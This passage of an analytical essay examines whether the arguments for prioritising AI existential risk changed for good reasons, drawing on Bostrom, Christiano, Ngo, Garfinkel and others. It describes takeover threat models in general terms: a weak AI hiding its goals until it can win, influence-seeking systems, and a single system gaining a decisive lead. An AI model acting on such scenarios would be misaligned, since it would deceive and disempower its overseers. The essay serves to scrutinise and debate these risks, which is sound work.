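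MacAskill reported the survey in reply to Hutchinson (2026), *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* Longtermists think that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. Hutchinson had noticed their concern moving from AI takeover to extreme concentration of human power. She thought some of that change had solid reasons behind it, but she also listed influences that could have caused it without justifying it. For example, many people outside the movement find concentrated power a more plausible danger than extinction, which gives longtermists an incentive, perhaps unconscious, to emphasise it.

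### The same priority under different moral views

Some people extend the reply to moral values. *Existential risk as common cause* (2018) starts with someone who thinks only art makes life worth living. This person has a reason to prevent extinction, because it would end all art. The same goes for friendship, knowledge, justice and almost anything else a person might value.

According to the essay, the stronger claim that preventing extinction is the most important thing to do also requires that extinction be fairly likely fairly soon and that people can do something about it. The essay exempts several groups from its argument, including people who care mainly about those close to them and people who think ethics is about honouring a value rather than producing more of it. The essay ends by noting that such convergence is "often suspicious". The argument covers only extinction, while Adamczewski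 thought that misuse and structural harm would rarely be existential.

Some people keep the priority under quite different moral views. *Simplify EA pitches to holy shit x-risk* is an essay by an AI safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic ("EA" is effective altruism and "x-risk" is existential risk). The researcher cares more about people alive now than those in the distant future and doesn't really identify as a longtermist, but thinks this makes essentially no difference to what they should do.

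Others doubt that AI risk would keep its top ranking so easily. In a comment on *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, a 2025 forum announcement, one reader agreed that people can care about existential risk without longtermism, but thought that putting it first probably requires something like longtermism. The reader argued that work against factory farming looks much more cost-effective in the near term. Another replied that preventing extinction would save many years of healthy life, and that campaigning for a pause in AI development might do so very cheaply. That reply at least compared AI with another cause. Others in the thread said that AI could kill everyone's children, which shows that the danger matters on nearly any view, but not that it should come first.

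### The argument that AI makes other causes pointless

In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours said it would put its new effort into helping people make the transition to AGI safe. It thought that companies might plausibly develop AGI within a decade and that few people were working on the risks. *The soul of EA is in trouble* (2025) described a growing sense among prominent effective altruist groups that making AGI go well was "functionally all that matters".

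Some people went further and argued that if AGI is coming soon, work on other causes is pointless. In July 2025, a team of researchers who compare causes for the movement examined three versions of this argument. In the optimistic version, AI that shares our goals will cure malaria and end factory farming, so people don't need to do it now. In the pessimistic version, misaligned AI will kill everyone, and nothing else will have mattered. In the third, AI will change the world so unpredictably that charities should save their resources and wait. All three versions lead to the conclusion that AI should come first.

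That looks like Oliver's reasoning, but it could still be sound. If the whole value of the future depends on how AI's arrival goes, AI does come first on every forecast. The researchers identified this bottleneck as the shared assumption. The argument also assumes that only direct work on AI can make its arrival go well.

They raised objections to each version. Even if AI ends malaria in five years, bed nets will have saved lives in the meantime. The obstacle also may not be a lack of intelligence. Excellent HIV drugs already exist, but political decisions in the United States have dismantled much of the system for delivering them, which is estimated to cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030. AI could make meat substitutes cheaper, but it could also make factory farming more profitable. In the pessimistic version, if there is a 10% chance that AI destroys everything, other work keeps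 its value in the remaining 90% of cases. People don't stop all other work because of the risk of nuclear war. Charities that wait may also lose the people who know how to do the work.

The researchers also noticed that the argument undermines its own conclusion. If a superintelligent AI will solve every problem, it may solve AI safety too. If the future is too unpredictable for charities to plan, it may also be too unpredictable for AI safety researchers. They recalled Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that by the end of the century, barring something quite unforeseeable, the world would see human extinction, a collapse into barbarism or a single world government. None of these happened, and ordinary diplomacy still mattered after the invention of nuclear weapons.

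This is a good case against calling other causes useless, but it doesn't show that any of them outranks AI. One reader said people had always put AI first mainly because it was a bigger problem, whether or not it made other work pointless. The researchers answered that they had deliberately set that comparison aside. Another reader suggested that the researchers consider a milder claim, that AI reduces the value of other work by 50 to 90%. They replied that AI could also raise the value of some projects, for example by making it more urgent to restrict the ingredients of biological weapons.

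A third reader applied Lewis's warning to the other causes, writing that it would be surprising if the list of most important causes were much the same whether or not AGI was coming soon. The researchers had argued that work on pandemics or poverty could also help AI go well. In a footnote, they answered the charge of suspicious convergence by saying that there were plausible mechanisms, and that they had claimed only that such work would contribute, not that it was the best way to make AI safe.

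### Shared benefits and shared first places

One member of the Effective Altruism Forum complained that people give Lewis's essay far too much weight, calling it speculative and ungrounded in the real world. The member gave examples of good causes that seem to help in several ways. One of the best climate charities is apparently also among the best for air pollution, treating children for intestinal worms may improve their education, and meat grown from cells could help the climate as well as animals.

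Another member answered that an action can help several causes without being the best option for each of them. Switching from coal to gas cuts air pollution about fifteenfold but carbon emissions only about twofold, and removing sulphur from diesel helps the air a great deal but the climate very little. A campaign for meat substitutes would probably start with chicken if it aimed to spare animals, and with beef if it aimed to cut emissions. Someone else pointed out that the benefits to education and later income were a main reason for recommending worm treatment, so they were not a coincidence.

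The first member then accepted that the best option for one purpose is very unlikely to be the best for another, but still claimed that if a project has good evidence behind it for two purposes, and nobody has good evidence about a third, one should expect it to do fairly well on the third. Lewis allowed that an indirect measure can sometimes beat a direct estimate when the direct estimate is very hard to make. This does little to support prioritizing AI, because at the time of the shift none of the arguments for doing so had the kind of evidence that exists for worm treatment.

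The distinction does apply to AI, though. Hutchinson gives examples of measures that would help against both extinction and totalitarianism, such as a pause in AI development or better protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. It is unsurprising that some measures help with several dangers, but it would be much more surprising if working on AI were the best way to reduce each of them.

### Ranking causes and collecting arguments

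Suspicious convergence differs from the written bottom line, which is an error in how a person gathers arguments and can happen with a single standard, as in Yudkowsky's auction. Suspicious convergence concerns how an option ranks on several standards, and an honest person can fall into it. For example, someone who sincerely overestimates how powerful AI will be may score every cause carefully and still wrongly rank AI first on every standard.

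The two errors also call for different checks. Detecting a written bottom line means looking for arguments a person left out, while testing a convergence means comparing the favored option with the next best one. Lewis complained that people who said poverty charities were best for the far future rarely compared them with other ways of improving it. Likewise, someone who puts AI first because of misuse should be able to explain why it ranks above engineered pandemics, and someone who puts it first because of war should be able to explain why it ranks above nuclear policy.

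A person can make both errors at once, though what looks like bias sometimes has an innocent cause. When Lewis's essay appeared, Hutchinson ran Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. She replied that others assumed she thought poverty was the most important cause and kept asking her to defend it, although she was deeply uncertain. She thought people who often have to argue for one cause may come to believe their own case, and that listeners may mistake a deliberate defence for rationalisation.

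Lewis suggested looking at the order in which people came across the ideas. If people who cared about opera before they thought about welfare claim that opera is best for both, and people who came to the two in the other order do not, at least one group is probably biased. For AI, one could compare people who studied the technology before war with people who studied war first. Lewis warned that such patterns are hard to interpret. People usually hear about obscure causes after better-known ones, and those who hear about them at all tend to be better informed, so the pattern could look the same whichever cause deserved priority.

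## The view that old and new arguments rest on the same idea

Ngo's warning matters only if AI safety researchers replaced their original arguments with different ones. Some people who had followed the field from its early days thought this had not happened. Wei Dai told Ngo that many of the supposedly newer arguments had come up in early discussions. He thought people had later written them up less clearly, or given them less emphasis than the claim that maximisers are dangerous.

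### What early writers already feared

One of Dai's examples is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. An obedient AI would be enough if disobedience were the only danger, but the proposal also guards against the failings of the people who give the orders. Dai gave an even earlier example, Yudkowsky's SysOp Scenario, in which an AI in effect replaces the laws of physics with a safer set of rules.

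Dai also explained why early writers hoped for a singleton, a single authority that makes the world's most important decisions. They thought one AI was likely to leap ahead of the others, and some also feared a world of competing AIs. Dai also thought that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right, and that competitive pressure, poor coordination and human failings would probably get in the way. He had made this argument since the early days, but "apparently not very successfully", given that Ngo had left it off his list.

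The age of these arguments is evidence against the suspicion that people chose the conclusion first and looked for reasons afterwards. A substitute for a failed argument would appear after the failure, whereas Bostrom was already writing about competition eroding human values in 2004. But people can also return to an old argument when their favourite one fails. Dai's examples from Yudkowsky are also designs for a safe AI, so they show that Yudkowsky had human failings in mind, but not that he had made a full case for prioritising AI because of them. Dai's reply therefore defends the early writers better than it defends the people who changed careers after reading *Superintelligence*, who had mostly met the argument about a sudden jump in AI capabilities and a misaligned system.

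Another reader of the exchange suggested why recursive self-improvement had faded from the discussion. When programs could do very little, writers found it hard to imagine engineers building a dangerous machine piece by piece, so they supposed that an early AI would build the rest itself. Later successes with narrow systems made self-improvement less necessary. If taking over the world requires 5 abilities rather than 500, people may build all of them directly. This reader thought the change was mostly one of emphasis.

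### A first picture that later writers filled in

Sammy Martin made a more ambitious case in 2020 in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel's online discussion of his interview with 80,000 Hours. Martin thought the classic argument relied on three abstract ideas, which were all correct but which people had applied too literally.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, illustrates it with an alien who credibly offers a million dollars for every paperclip people make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many paperclips, so a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake should have none either. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals make power useful, since an agent with more resources can usually achieve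 more of what it wants. Martin's remaining idea was that AI progress will eventually become very fast.

Martin thought each idea needs further assumptions before it leads to a catastrophe. Someone has to show that the orthogonality thesis holds for the way engineers actually develop AI, and that the resulting systems will have goals that make seizing power worthwhile. In his view, early writers had a "vague philosophical picture", which later ones filled in, as scientists do when a field is new. He thought the only mistake was to treat the picture as the whole argument.

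His earlier essay, *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, applies this idea to the speed of AI progress. MacAskill had said in an interview that many of the most prominent people no longer pushed Bostrom's arguments. Martin replied that one part of those arguments still had wide support, the claim that an AI better than people at everything relevant would improve itself very quickly. That claim doesn't settle how progress would get from its present rate to that one. It might accelerate steadily, because AI that speeds up research a little will probably come before AI that speeds it up enormously. A sudden jump requires a threshold, like the critical mass in a nuclear bomb, below which self-improvement dies out and above which each improvement leads to more. Christiano likewise said that people working on alignment roughly agreed that progress would be explosive by the time AI reached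 human level, and disagreed mainly about what would happen before then.

Martin concluded that people should be more confident that researchers have been right about some basic matters since the 2000s. That is reasonable for the three abstract ideas, but these were never enough to show that catastrophe was likely. In Bostrom's argument, the sudden jump explained how one project could outrun its rivals and why people would have no chance to learn from earlier failures. Progress that becomes very fast only after years of experience with weaker systems does much less to explain either. Someone who expects gradual progress can agree that a superhuman AI introduced into a world without other AIs would race ahead, and still not worry, because they don't expect that situation to arise.

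### What each argument adds to the common idea

Garfinkel told Martin that he too saw an idea shared by the classic argument and Christiano's *What failure looks like*. The idea is that if people create AI systems that are broadly more powerful than they are and have different goals, this would be bad "because we couldn't stop them from doing things we don't want". As the systems become more sophisticated, it might also be hard to make sure that none of them has "subtle but extremely important divergences" in its goals.

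Garfinkel deliberately left the sudden jump out of this common idea, which doesn't require a single winner either. He wrote that if several badly misaligned AIs existed, he would not count on them to balance each other out, just as endangered gorillas should not count on wars between human communities to protect them. The common idea leaves open why people would fail to prevent or correct the divergence, and the two arguments give different reasons.

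| What the common idea leaves open | Classic argument | *What failure looks like* |
|---|---|---|
| Why would an AI's goals diverge from ours? | Nobody can write down a goal that captures human values precisely | Training rewards what people can measure, and influence-seeking systems also score well |
| Why would people not notice in time? | A weak system hides its goals until it is strong enough to win | Measured results look good, and influence-seeking systems make themselves useful |
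| Why could people not correct it afterwards? | One system gains a decisive lead | People depend on systems too complex to repair, and competitors overtake anyone who slows down |

Christiano borrowed from the older argument. In *What failure looks like*, he worried that machine learning would often produce influence-seeking systems, because many different goals could lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its makers intended is a much narrower target. This reasoning combines the orthogonality thesis with instrumental convergence and applies them to training. He also saw a reason for reassurance. Because training changes successful systems a little at a time, a system might settle into doing roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to gain anything by seeking influence. He wrote that he did not know how often influence-seeking would appear, though he thought it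 very plausible that it would appear by default. He also said that none of the concerns in the piece was new.

That is good evidence of continuity, since the person most responsible for the newer argument did not see it as a fresh start. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said that a listener could cut almost every factor he would discuss and still be left with some risk. If so, the case for risk may survive without the sudden jump. But "some risk" is a much weaker claim than Bostrom's conclusion that catastrophe is likely.

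### Ngo's second species argument

Ngo later added a note to his 2019 list saying that he now regarded several of its items as parts of one argument, which he called the second species argument. These items were the danger of maximisers, the target loading problem, the prosaic alignment problem and part of his argument that AI will have very large effects.

Richard Ngo set out the argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). Humans control the world more than any other species does because their intelligence lets them run complex societies and use advanced technology. AIs will eventually surpass people at the tasks that maintain this control. If the AIs don't want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth and lose the ability to create a worthwhile future. Ngo thought this version too vague, so he broke it into four premises: people will build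 AIs much more intelligent than themselves, these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, the goals will conflict with human ones, and the AIs will therefore gain control of humanity's future. He argued that there is a significant chance of all this happening unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, thinks the second species argument is the most succinct case for worrying. His version has one premise, that these AIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and the conclusion "That's scary." He calls the argument "very far from airtight logic", though he likes the intuition behind it.

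Ngo's merger of the arguments supports the continuity view, but he would have had less work to do if they had plainly been one argument all along. He wrote the report because early arguments were less relevant to modern machine learning, while more recent ones were scattered and brief. He also left some arguments out. One item on the 2019 list, inspired by Dai, said that humans themselves might not be safe with great power, and Ngo wrote that he no longer really thought of it as an AI safety problem. The idea he used to unite the other arguments therefore doesn't cover human failings, one of the concerns Dai offered as evidence that little had changed.

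If the old and new arguments rest on the same premise, anyone who refutes that premise refutes them all. People who defend the shift by saying that the reasons were always the same therefore cannot also claim that several lines of thought independently reached the same conclusion.

### Premises that fall short and premises that are false

In his reply to Martin, Garfinkel agreed that the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses were correct as people traditionally stated them. But he thought people had drawn mistaken conclusions from them in the classic argument, because the theses were "not nearly sufficient" to establish a high level of risk, even though people had often presented them as almost enough.

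The claim about growth, by contrast, might be wrong even in Martin's cautious version, because economists have not settled whether growth will eventually become much faster. The classic argument went further. In a well-known debate, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson both assumed that growth would become much faster, and disagreed about how sudden, extreme and localised the increase would be. Garfinkel wrote that if growth is unlikely to speed up in that sudden and localised way, one of the classic argument's premises was mistaken as well as insufficient.

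People can repair an insufficient premise by adding to it, but they have to replace a false one. Martin treated insufficiency as fairly harmless, but it should still lower confidence somewhat. Suppose someone put the chance of catastrophe at 40% because they thought the two abstract theses almost settled the matter. They then notice that the argument needs another premise, which they think has a 50% chance of being true. Unless they know of another route to catastrophe, their estimate should fall to 20%. It should rise again only if they find good evidence for the missing premise, and stating the premise is not evidence for it.

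Some attempts to work out the argument in more detail have also made it less alarming. Garfinkel pointed out that an AI system's goals and abilities usually take shape together during training. For example, someone who trains a house-cleaning robot only to minimise dust will notice that this is a bad goal long before the robot learns how to take over the world, and probably before it learns to open doors. If this holds generally, the orthogonality thesis can be true of possible minds without describing the ones engineers will build.

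Dai disagreed. He thought GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, looked more like a system that gained its abilities first, with its goals to be chosen later. And if goals and abilities are tied together, he argued, that could be worse news, because people might know which goals they wanted but be able to build only systems with other goals. Garfinkel accepted this possibility but did not expect disaster. He thought developers would have strong commercial reasons to solve the problem, and that nobody sane would knowingly release a system likely to destroy them. Both accept the abstract thesis, so it can't settle their disagreement, which is about how training works and how developers will behave.

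### How much danger the common idea implies

The common idea gives a reason to expect harm if AI systems become more powerful than people and have goals that diverge from ours. The likelihood of a catastrophe therefore depends on whether those two conditions hold. Ngo was most confident that people would build highly intelligent AIs, and next most confident that misaligned agents would gain control if they existed. He was less sure that the AIs' goals would be misaligned, and least sure that the AIs would be agents with large-scale goals. The common idea therefore mainly supports the claim that misaligned agents would gain control, which he already found fairly convincing, and gives the least support to the two claims he doubted most.

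Small differences in confidence about each premise also lead to large differences in confidence about the conclusion. If someone thinks each of Ngo's four premises is 80% likely, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is 41%. At 60% each it is 13%, and at 30% each it is less than 1%. People with any of these estimates could agree that powerful AIs with different goals would be dangerous. Garfinkel, who accepted the common idea, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at 0.1% to 1%.

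*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out Carlsmith's longer argument premise by premise. The argument also requires such systems to be feasible and affordable by 2070, some of them to seek power in ways that permanently disempower humanity, and that outcome to count as an existential catastrophe. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questioned an earlier step, whether superhuman systems would be "goal-directed". Adamczewski had linked Grace to the prosaic alignment argument, so supporters of this newer argument were also looking for flaws in it.

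Some writers skip steps in going from the general idea to a high probability. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* reconstructs the argument from two premises, that a superintelligence beyond human control is possible and that the orthogonality thesis is true. These premises show only that such an AI might have a goal at odds with human existence. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* describes how easily readers infer something stronger. The thesis is that it is possible for a very intelligent agent to have almost any goal, but readers can mistake this for the claim that all goals are about equally likely, which would make an AI with goals people like a rare accident.

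*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) contains a similar inference about physical conditions. Its "human fragility argument" is that people need particular physical, chemical and biological conditions to survive, so most possible future states of the Earth would kill everyone. An AI that could transform the planet unstoppably would therefore be likely to bring about one of these states if people deployed it without trying to make it safe. That would follow if the AI picked a future at random. But most arrangements of a car's parts won't move, and factories still make working cars because engineers choose and test the arrangement. The fragility argument is a good reason to try to make AI safe, but it leaves open how likely the attempt is to fail.

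A more recent argument is almost as general. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from the premises that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. For the second premise, they argue that companies will build AI workers to serve some people's interests over others', which will bring the AIs into conflict with people, and that power would help an AI achieve whatever goals it had.

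Svarc replied in *Defending Alignment* that conflict does not entail destruction. Nation states also pursue long-term goals, favour some people over others and come into serious conflict with some of them, but that alone would not convince anyone that states will destroy humanity. A critic would want a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and the psychology of the leaders who control them. Svarc also thought that instrumental convergence was too weak to show that AI would destroy humanity. A father needs some power to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always want more. The conclusion requires assuming that, for a wide range of plausible goals, an AI would do best by pursuing power even at the cost of destroying humanity.

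Cappelen and colleagues answered that people may be unable to deter AIs vastly more powerful than themselves. They added that they were considering thousands of years, over which nation states do pose a serious risk of extinction. The point about deterrence is a fair objection to comparing AIs with nation states, because a government's own citizens and other states can restrain it. But it concerns whether people could restrain an AI, and Svarc had asked why an AI would want to destroy humanity. Considering thousands of years makes a high probability easier to defend but less useful for deciding what to work on now. Cappelen and colleagues also count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction, so their conclusion is broader than it sounds.

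Their method may also raise the estimate. They list the ways humanity might survive, estimate how likely each one is to fail, and treat the remaining probability as the chance of destruction. In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung objected that the list might be incomplete, in which case some futures where people survive would be counted as destruction. His example is a world with many superhuman AIs, some versions of which don't fit any of the listed stories well.

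### Whether misuse and structural risk belong under it

The common idea requires an AI whose goals diverge from people's, so it doesn't cover misuse. If a terrorist asks an AI to design a lethal pathogen and it does so, the AI's goal matches its user's. One could stretch the idea to cover this case by treating the terrorist and the AI as a single powerful agent with goals hostile to everyone else's. But then it would apply equally to a terrorist with a stolen nuclear weapon, and would no longer explain what is special about AI.

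Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans by who intends the killing: a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself or no one. Only one of these five pathways depends on an AI's intent to kill. The shared idea may also cover some unintended deaths, such as those caused by an AI pursuing another goal, but it does not cover killings that people plan. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) similarly finds two main pathways in the literature, one through accidents and misuse and another, which gets more attention, through AI goals that conflict with human interests.

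Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, proposes a broader common idea. He thinks the fundamental danger is the raw power that superintelligence would confer, which would make dangerous technologies easier to create whether or not any AI escaped control. This idea covers misuse, and he says it is not new. It differs from Garfinkel's idea and has different consequences. Nielsen thinks people who find rogue AI implausible have wrongly dismissed the whole danger, and that much alignment work, though well intentioned, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. Someone who worries mainly about misaligned goals, however, would have a strong reason to support that work.

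Structural risk fits Garfinkel's idea no better. In the railway interpretation of the First World War, no machine had the wrong goals. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo placed misuse and harmful structural change outside the second species argument. He also placed half of Christiano's account there, the slow loss of control as institutions pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want. Garfinkel had counted Christiano's scenario as an instance of the common idea, so the two disagreed about what that idea covers. Ngo was reluctant to give the structural arguments much weight until people had examined them more thoroughly.

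A person who moved from Bostrom's argument to the influence-seeking systems in Christiano's can therefore say that their basic reason stayed the same, but someone who moved to misuse or great-power war has to defend the new reason separately. A reader of Adamczewski's summary pointed out one surviving link between the old argument and structural risk. Countries or companies may enter an arms race because they expect a sudden jump in capability to reward whoever gets there first. That race can be dangerous even if the jump never comes, as long as enough competitors believe it will.

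## The view that the reasons changed because the evidence did

People who accept that misuse and structural risk are new reasons for concern can still defend the shift. Researchers knew much more about AI in 2019 than in 2014, and it would have been strange if people worried about AI had learned nothing that changed their arguments.

One participant on a forum where many AI safety researchers publish found this explanation too easy. They thought researchers would have refined the old arguments if those had been sound, but many of the later arguments looked new. Another participant replied that arguments change in any active field, and that finding a new danger is not evidence against the ones Bostrom described. Someone else suggested that mistaken ideas can be necessary steps, and that researchers may have had to work with utility functions for a while before they could see what was wrong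 with treating every advanced AI as a maximiser.

Machine learning gave people who argued for AI risk something specific to learn from. Many early writers pictured a programmer writing a goal into a machine. Developers of neural networks, the kind of program behind most modern AI, instead choose a score, and a training process adjusts the network until it scores well. This can go wrong if the score doesn't match what the developers want, or if the network scores well in training but comes to pursue something else. The second failure is Ngo's target loading problem, which is easy to miss if one imagines a programmer typing in the goal. Participants in the forum discussion disagreed about whether it refined the classic argument or was a separate problem, since either failure can happen without the other.

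Researchers' choice of topics also depends on where they can make progress. One participant pointed out that Bostrom tried to lay out all the problems he could see, while later researchers worked for well-funded organisations that expected results on particular problems. A danger can disappear from their papers because nobody has found a way to study it, even if they all still believe it is real.

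### Losing one reason to fear the bomb

Beth Barnes's comparison with nuclear weapons, which Ngo used to answer his own warning, also applies to reasons that change over time. One of the four early fears on Ngo's list was a chain reaction much larger than expected. Some physicists who worked on the first bombs wondered whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and concluded from their calculations that it would not. Anyone who had feared the bomb mainly for that reason should have feared it less afterwards, but could rightly have gone on worrying about deliberate use. Their reasons would have changed because of the calculations, without any bias.

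In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Ngo added that people in the 1930s and early 1940s probably had other reasons to worry about nuclear weapons that seemed credible then and look silly now. People remember the fears that came true and forget the rest, so the history of a justified worry looks tidier than it was. It is therefore unfair to compare the full record of arguments about AI safety with what people remember of the arguments about nuclear weapons.

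Anyone who uses the comparison to defend the shift still has to name the equivalent of the physicists' calculation. The table lists new evidence that might explain each of the four changes Ngo saw in the field's arguments, along with an assessment of whether people could have made the same point without it.

| Change that Ngo saw | Evidence that might explain it | Could people have made the point earlier? |
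|---|---|---|
| More concern about the target loading problem | Developers train systems instead of writing goals by hand | Yes. Ngo's own illustration is human evolution |
| Less talk of self-improvement, more of computing power, and more belief in a slow takeoff | Systems improved as developers used more computing power | Largely. Hanson argued against a sudden jump years before Bostrom's book |
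| More interest in prosaic alignment | Machine learning kept succeeding without a breakthrough in understanding intelligence | Partly. Machine learning was already the leading approach in 2014 |
| Criticism of the coherence arguments | None needed | Yes. The criticism is about logic |

Machine learning made some of the newer arguments much easier to believe, but it can't explain all four changes. In a 2020 online discussion, Garfinkel also did not think new evidence could be the whole explanation, because people could have published many of the arguments for gradual progress more than a decade earlier, and in some cases did. He thought Christiano's 2018 essay against a fast takeoff had been especially influential, and saw no clear reason why someone could not have written it in the mid-2000s. Some people had become more optimistic once they noticed how machine learning differed from the older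 approach to AI, in which programmers wrote the rules. But machine learning had largely overtaken that approach by the time Bostrom's book appeared. Garfinkel also knew of little new evidence that AGI was far away, except that nobody had built it yet.

People are right to change their minds when they learn from an old argument they had overlooked, but the delay still needs explaining. Garfinkel thought something had gone wrong in how the community formed its beliefs, though he was not sure what. He noted that this would be true even if the updated views were mistaken, because the error would then be more recent.

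Dai objected that he and others had pointed out problems with the classic argument long before. Garfinkel agreed, and said that Hanson and Grace had written good critiques more than a decade earlier. This makes the delay harder to excuse, since the criticisms were available and many people choosing careers and causes apparently gave them little weight. Garfinkel blamed this partly on too many people deferring to the views of others they respected. He also thought people had often underestimated how uncertain and optimistic prominent members of the community were.

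### Newcomers, converts and misunderstandings

Ngo suggested three explanations for the changes he had noticed. Under explanation A, none of the original proponents changed their minds, but their arguments attracted newcomers, who then disagreed with them and worked out their own reasons. Under explanation B, some of the original proponents changed their minds significantly. Under explanation C, readers had misunderstood the original proponents, or the proponents had stressed some of their beliefs and neglected others, and only the emphasis changed.

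Ngo did not think any of these reflected badly on anyone, and he would have been surprised if one of them was mainly responsible for every change. But he thought A and B would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. Dai replied that some of A and B would happen in any field, even an important one, and that the changes were no greater than he would expect if AI safety were important.

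New evidence could explain the change under either A or B, since it might have led newcomers to disagree or founders to change their minds. Under C, nobody's beliefs changed, so there is nothing for evidence to explain. Participants in Garfinkel's 2020 discussion remembered the period differently, and their accounts support different explanations.

Garfinkel recalled that, a few years earlier, people in effective altruism who cared about the distant future had thought the risk was very high and that AGI would more likely than not come soon and suddenly. It was an open question whether to encourage anyone to start a PhD in machine learning, since it might be too late by the time they finished. He was confident that average views had changed over the previous three years, though he said his memory might be exaggerated. He was vague about his own earlier views.

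Max Daniel, who worked at the same Oxford institute, mostly did not recognise this account. He could not recall anyone seriously suggesting that there was no time for a doctorate. Most people he could think of with a considered view in 2017 still held roughly the same view, and one researcher who had expected AGI extremely soon now expected it even sooner. He agreed that concerns had become more varied. Some, like Dafoe's, were new, but he thought Christiano might only have been explaining in public what he had always believed. The clearest change he saw was that younger people had joined. Many had a background in machine learning, and they tended to agree with Christiano more than with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation Yudkowsky helped found.

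Daniel also dated the change earlier. He remembered staff at important organisations saying in summer 2017 that something else had replaced Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's picture of the risk. Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds came out in February 2018, so it may have spread a view that insiders already held. Daniel thought the main positions were already recognisable by mid-2016, only two years after *Superintelligence*. That leaves little time for new evidence to have produced them, which fits explanations A and C better than B.

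Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whom Daniel had given as an example of the younger group, said that his own experience was closer to Garfinkel's. He also rejected the idea that people's training explained their views, since none of the researchers Daniel had named came from machine learning. Shah had been studying programming languages and Adam Gleave distributed computer systems, while Christiano had a doctorate in theoretical computer science. Shah suspected that they had all chosen machine learning because they disagreed with MIRI's approach and thought machine learning would achieve more.

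Daniel accepted the correction. He added that he might have realised this from his own case, since he had studied pure mathematics, the usual background for MIRI's kind of research, but had long been sceptical of it. He still thought more people with a machine learning background were joining.

Shah's correction makes explanation A more favorable to Christiano's arguments. If newcomers had preferred those arguments only because they had trained in the same techniques, their preference would be little evidence that the arguments were better. It is stronger evidence if the arguments persuaded them to change subjects, since they had to give something up. But Shah did not show that the founders had changed their minds, and the people he described were still newcomers with their own views.

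Daniel's recollections also make it less likely that the community settled its disagreements by examining evidence together. He wrote that people who disagreed about fundamental questions sometimes stopped talking to each other. He shared an office for months with colleagues whose views he thought were badly wrong and never discussed the disagreement with them. He also remembered people in 2016 spending a long time interpreting short, cryptic, third-hand remarks by someone they considered an authority. These memories support Garfinkel's complaint about deference, though he and Daniel disagreed about much else.

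### A sceptic who became a funder

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities, and later led Open Philanthropy. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he described how he had gone from doubting the case for supporting work on AI risk to advocating it. The change had major consequences because Open Philanthropy became an important funder of that work.

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky published a long criticism of MIRI. He thought future AI might work like a tool, which gives people information, and that MIRI had wrongly assumed it would be an agent that acts on its own. He also noticed that hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI's arguments. He took this to mean that the experts had strong objections and had not bothered to publish them.

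Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* explains why Karnofsky's view changed. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI, he began to suspect that most experts had no concrete reasons to dismiss the subject, and were either uninterested in it or afraid of appearing unserious. Then Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and thought its message very similar to MIRI's, so he would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore it or pan it. Instead Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, agreed that there was an alignment problem. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms compelling, and he saw no AI researcher using his argument about tools. Friends in the field told him that many of Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues.

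Karnofsky also learned more about machine learning. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, and he came to think developers might find it much easier to build an effective agent this way than an effective tool. He had guessed that people would generally be able to see how an AI reached its decisions, but neural networks made this extremely hard.

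Karnofsky's account is a good reason to think that people in this debate sometimes changed their views because of evidence. He gave up a public position after a prediction failed. Ngo's warning concerns people who keep their conclusions, and Karnofsky changed his. What he learned about agents and neural networks also supports the claim that machine learning taught people something relevant. This evidence strengthened a step in the classic argument that does not depend on a sudden jump.

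But most of what Karnofsky learned was about other people. Finding that experts had no hidden objections removed a reason for doubt, but it didn't show that the argument was right. He also said that in future he would give more weight to arguments that were getting a lot of attention from relevant people in effective altruism. If members of the movement also treat a large funder's interest as a sign that an argument is good, each side could become more confident because of the other, with no new evidence about AI. Karnofsky said he was not certain that he had been right to change his mind.

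### Surveys of researchers' reasons

Surveys give a broader picture than memories of a few years in one community, which can mislead. In August 2020, a small team wrote to 135 researchers, most of them at leading organisations for AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The team asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option. In one scenario, named after Bostrom's book, a single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world. Two more came from Christiano's *What failure looks like*, and the last two were war and misuse.

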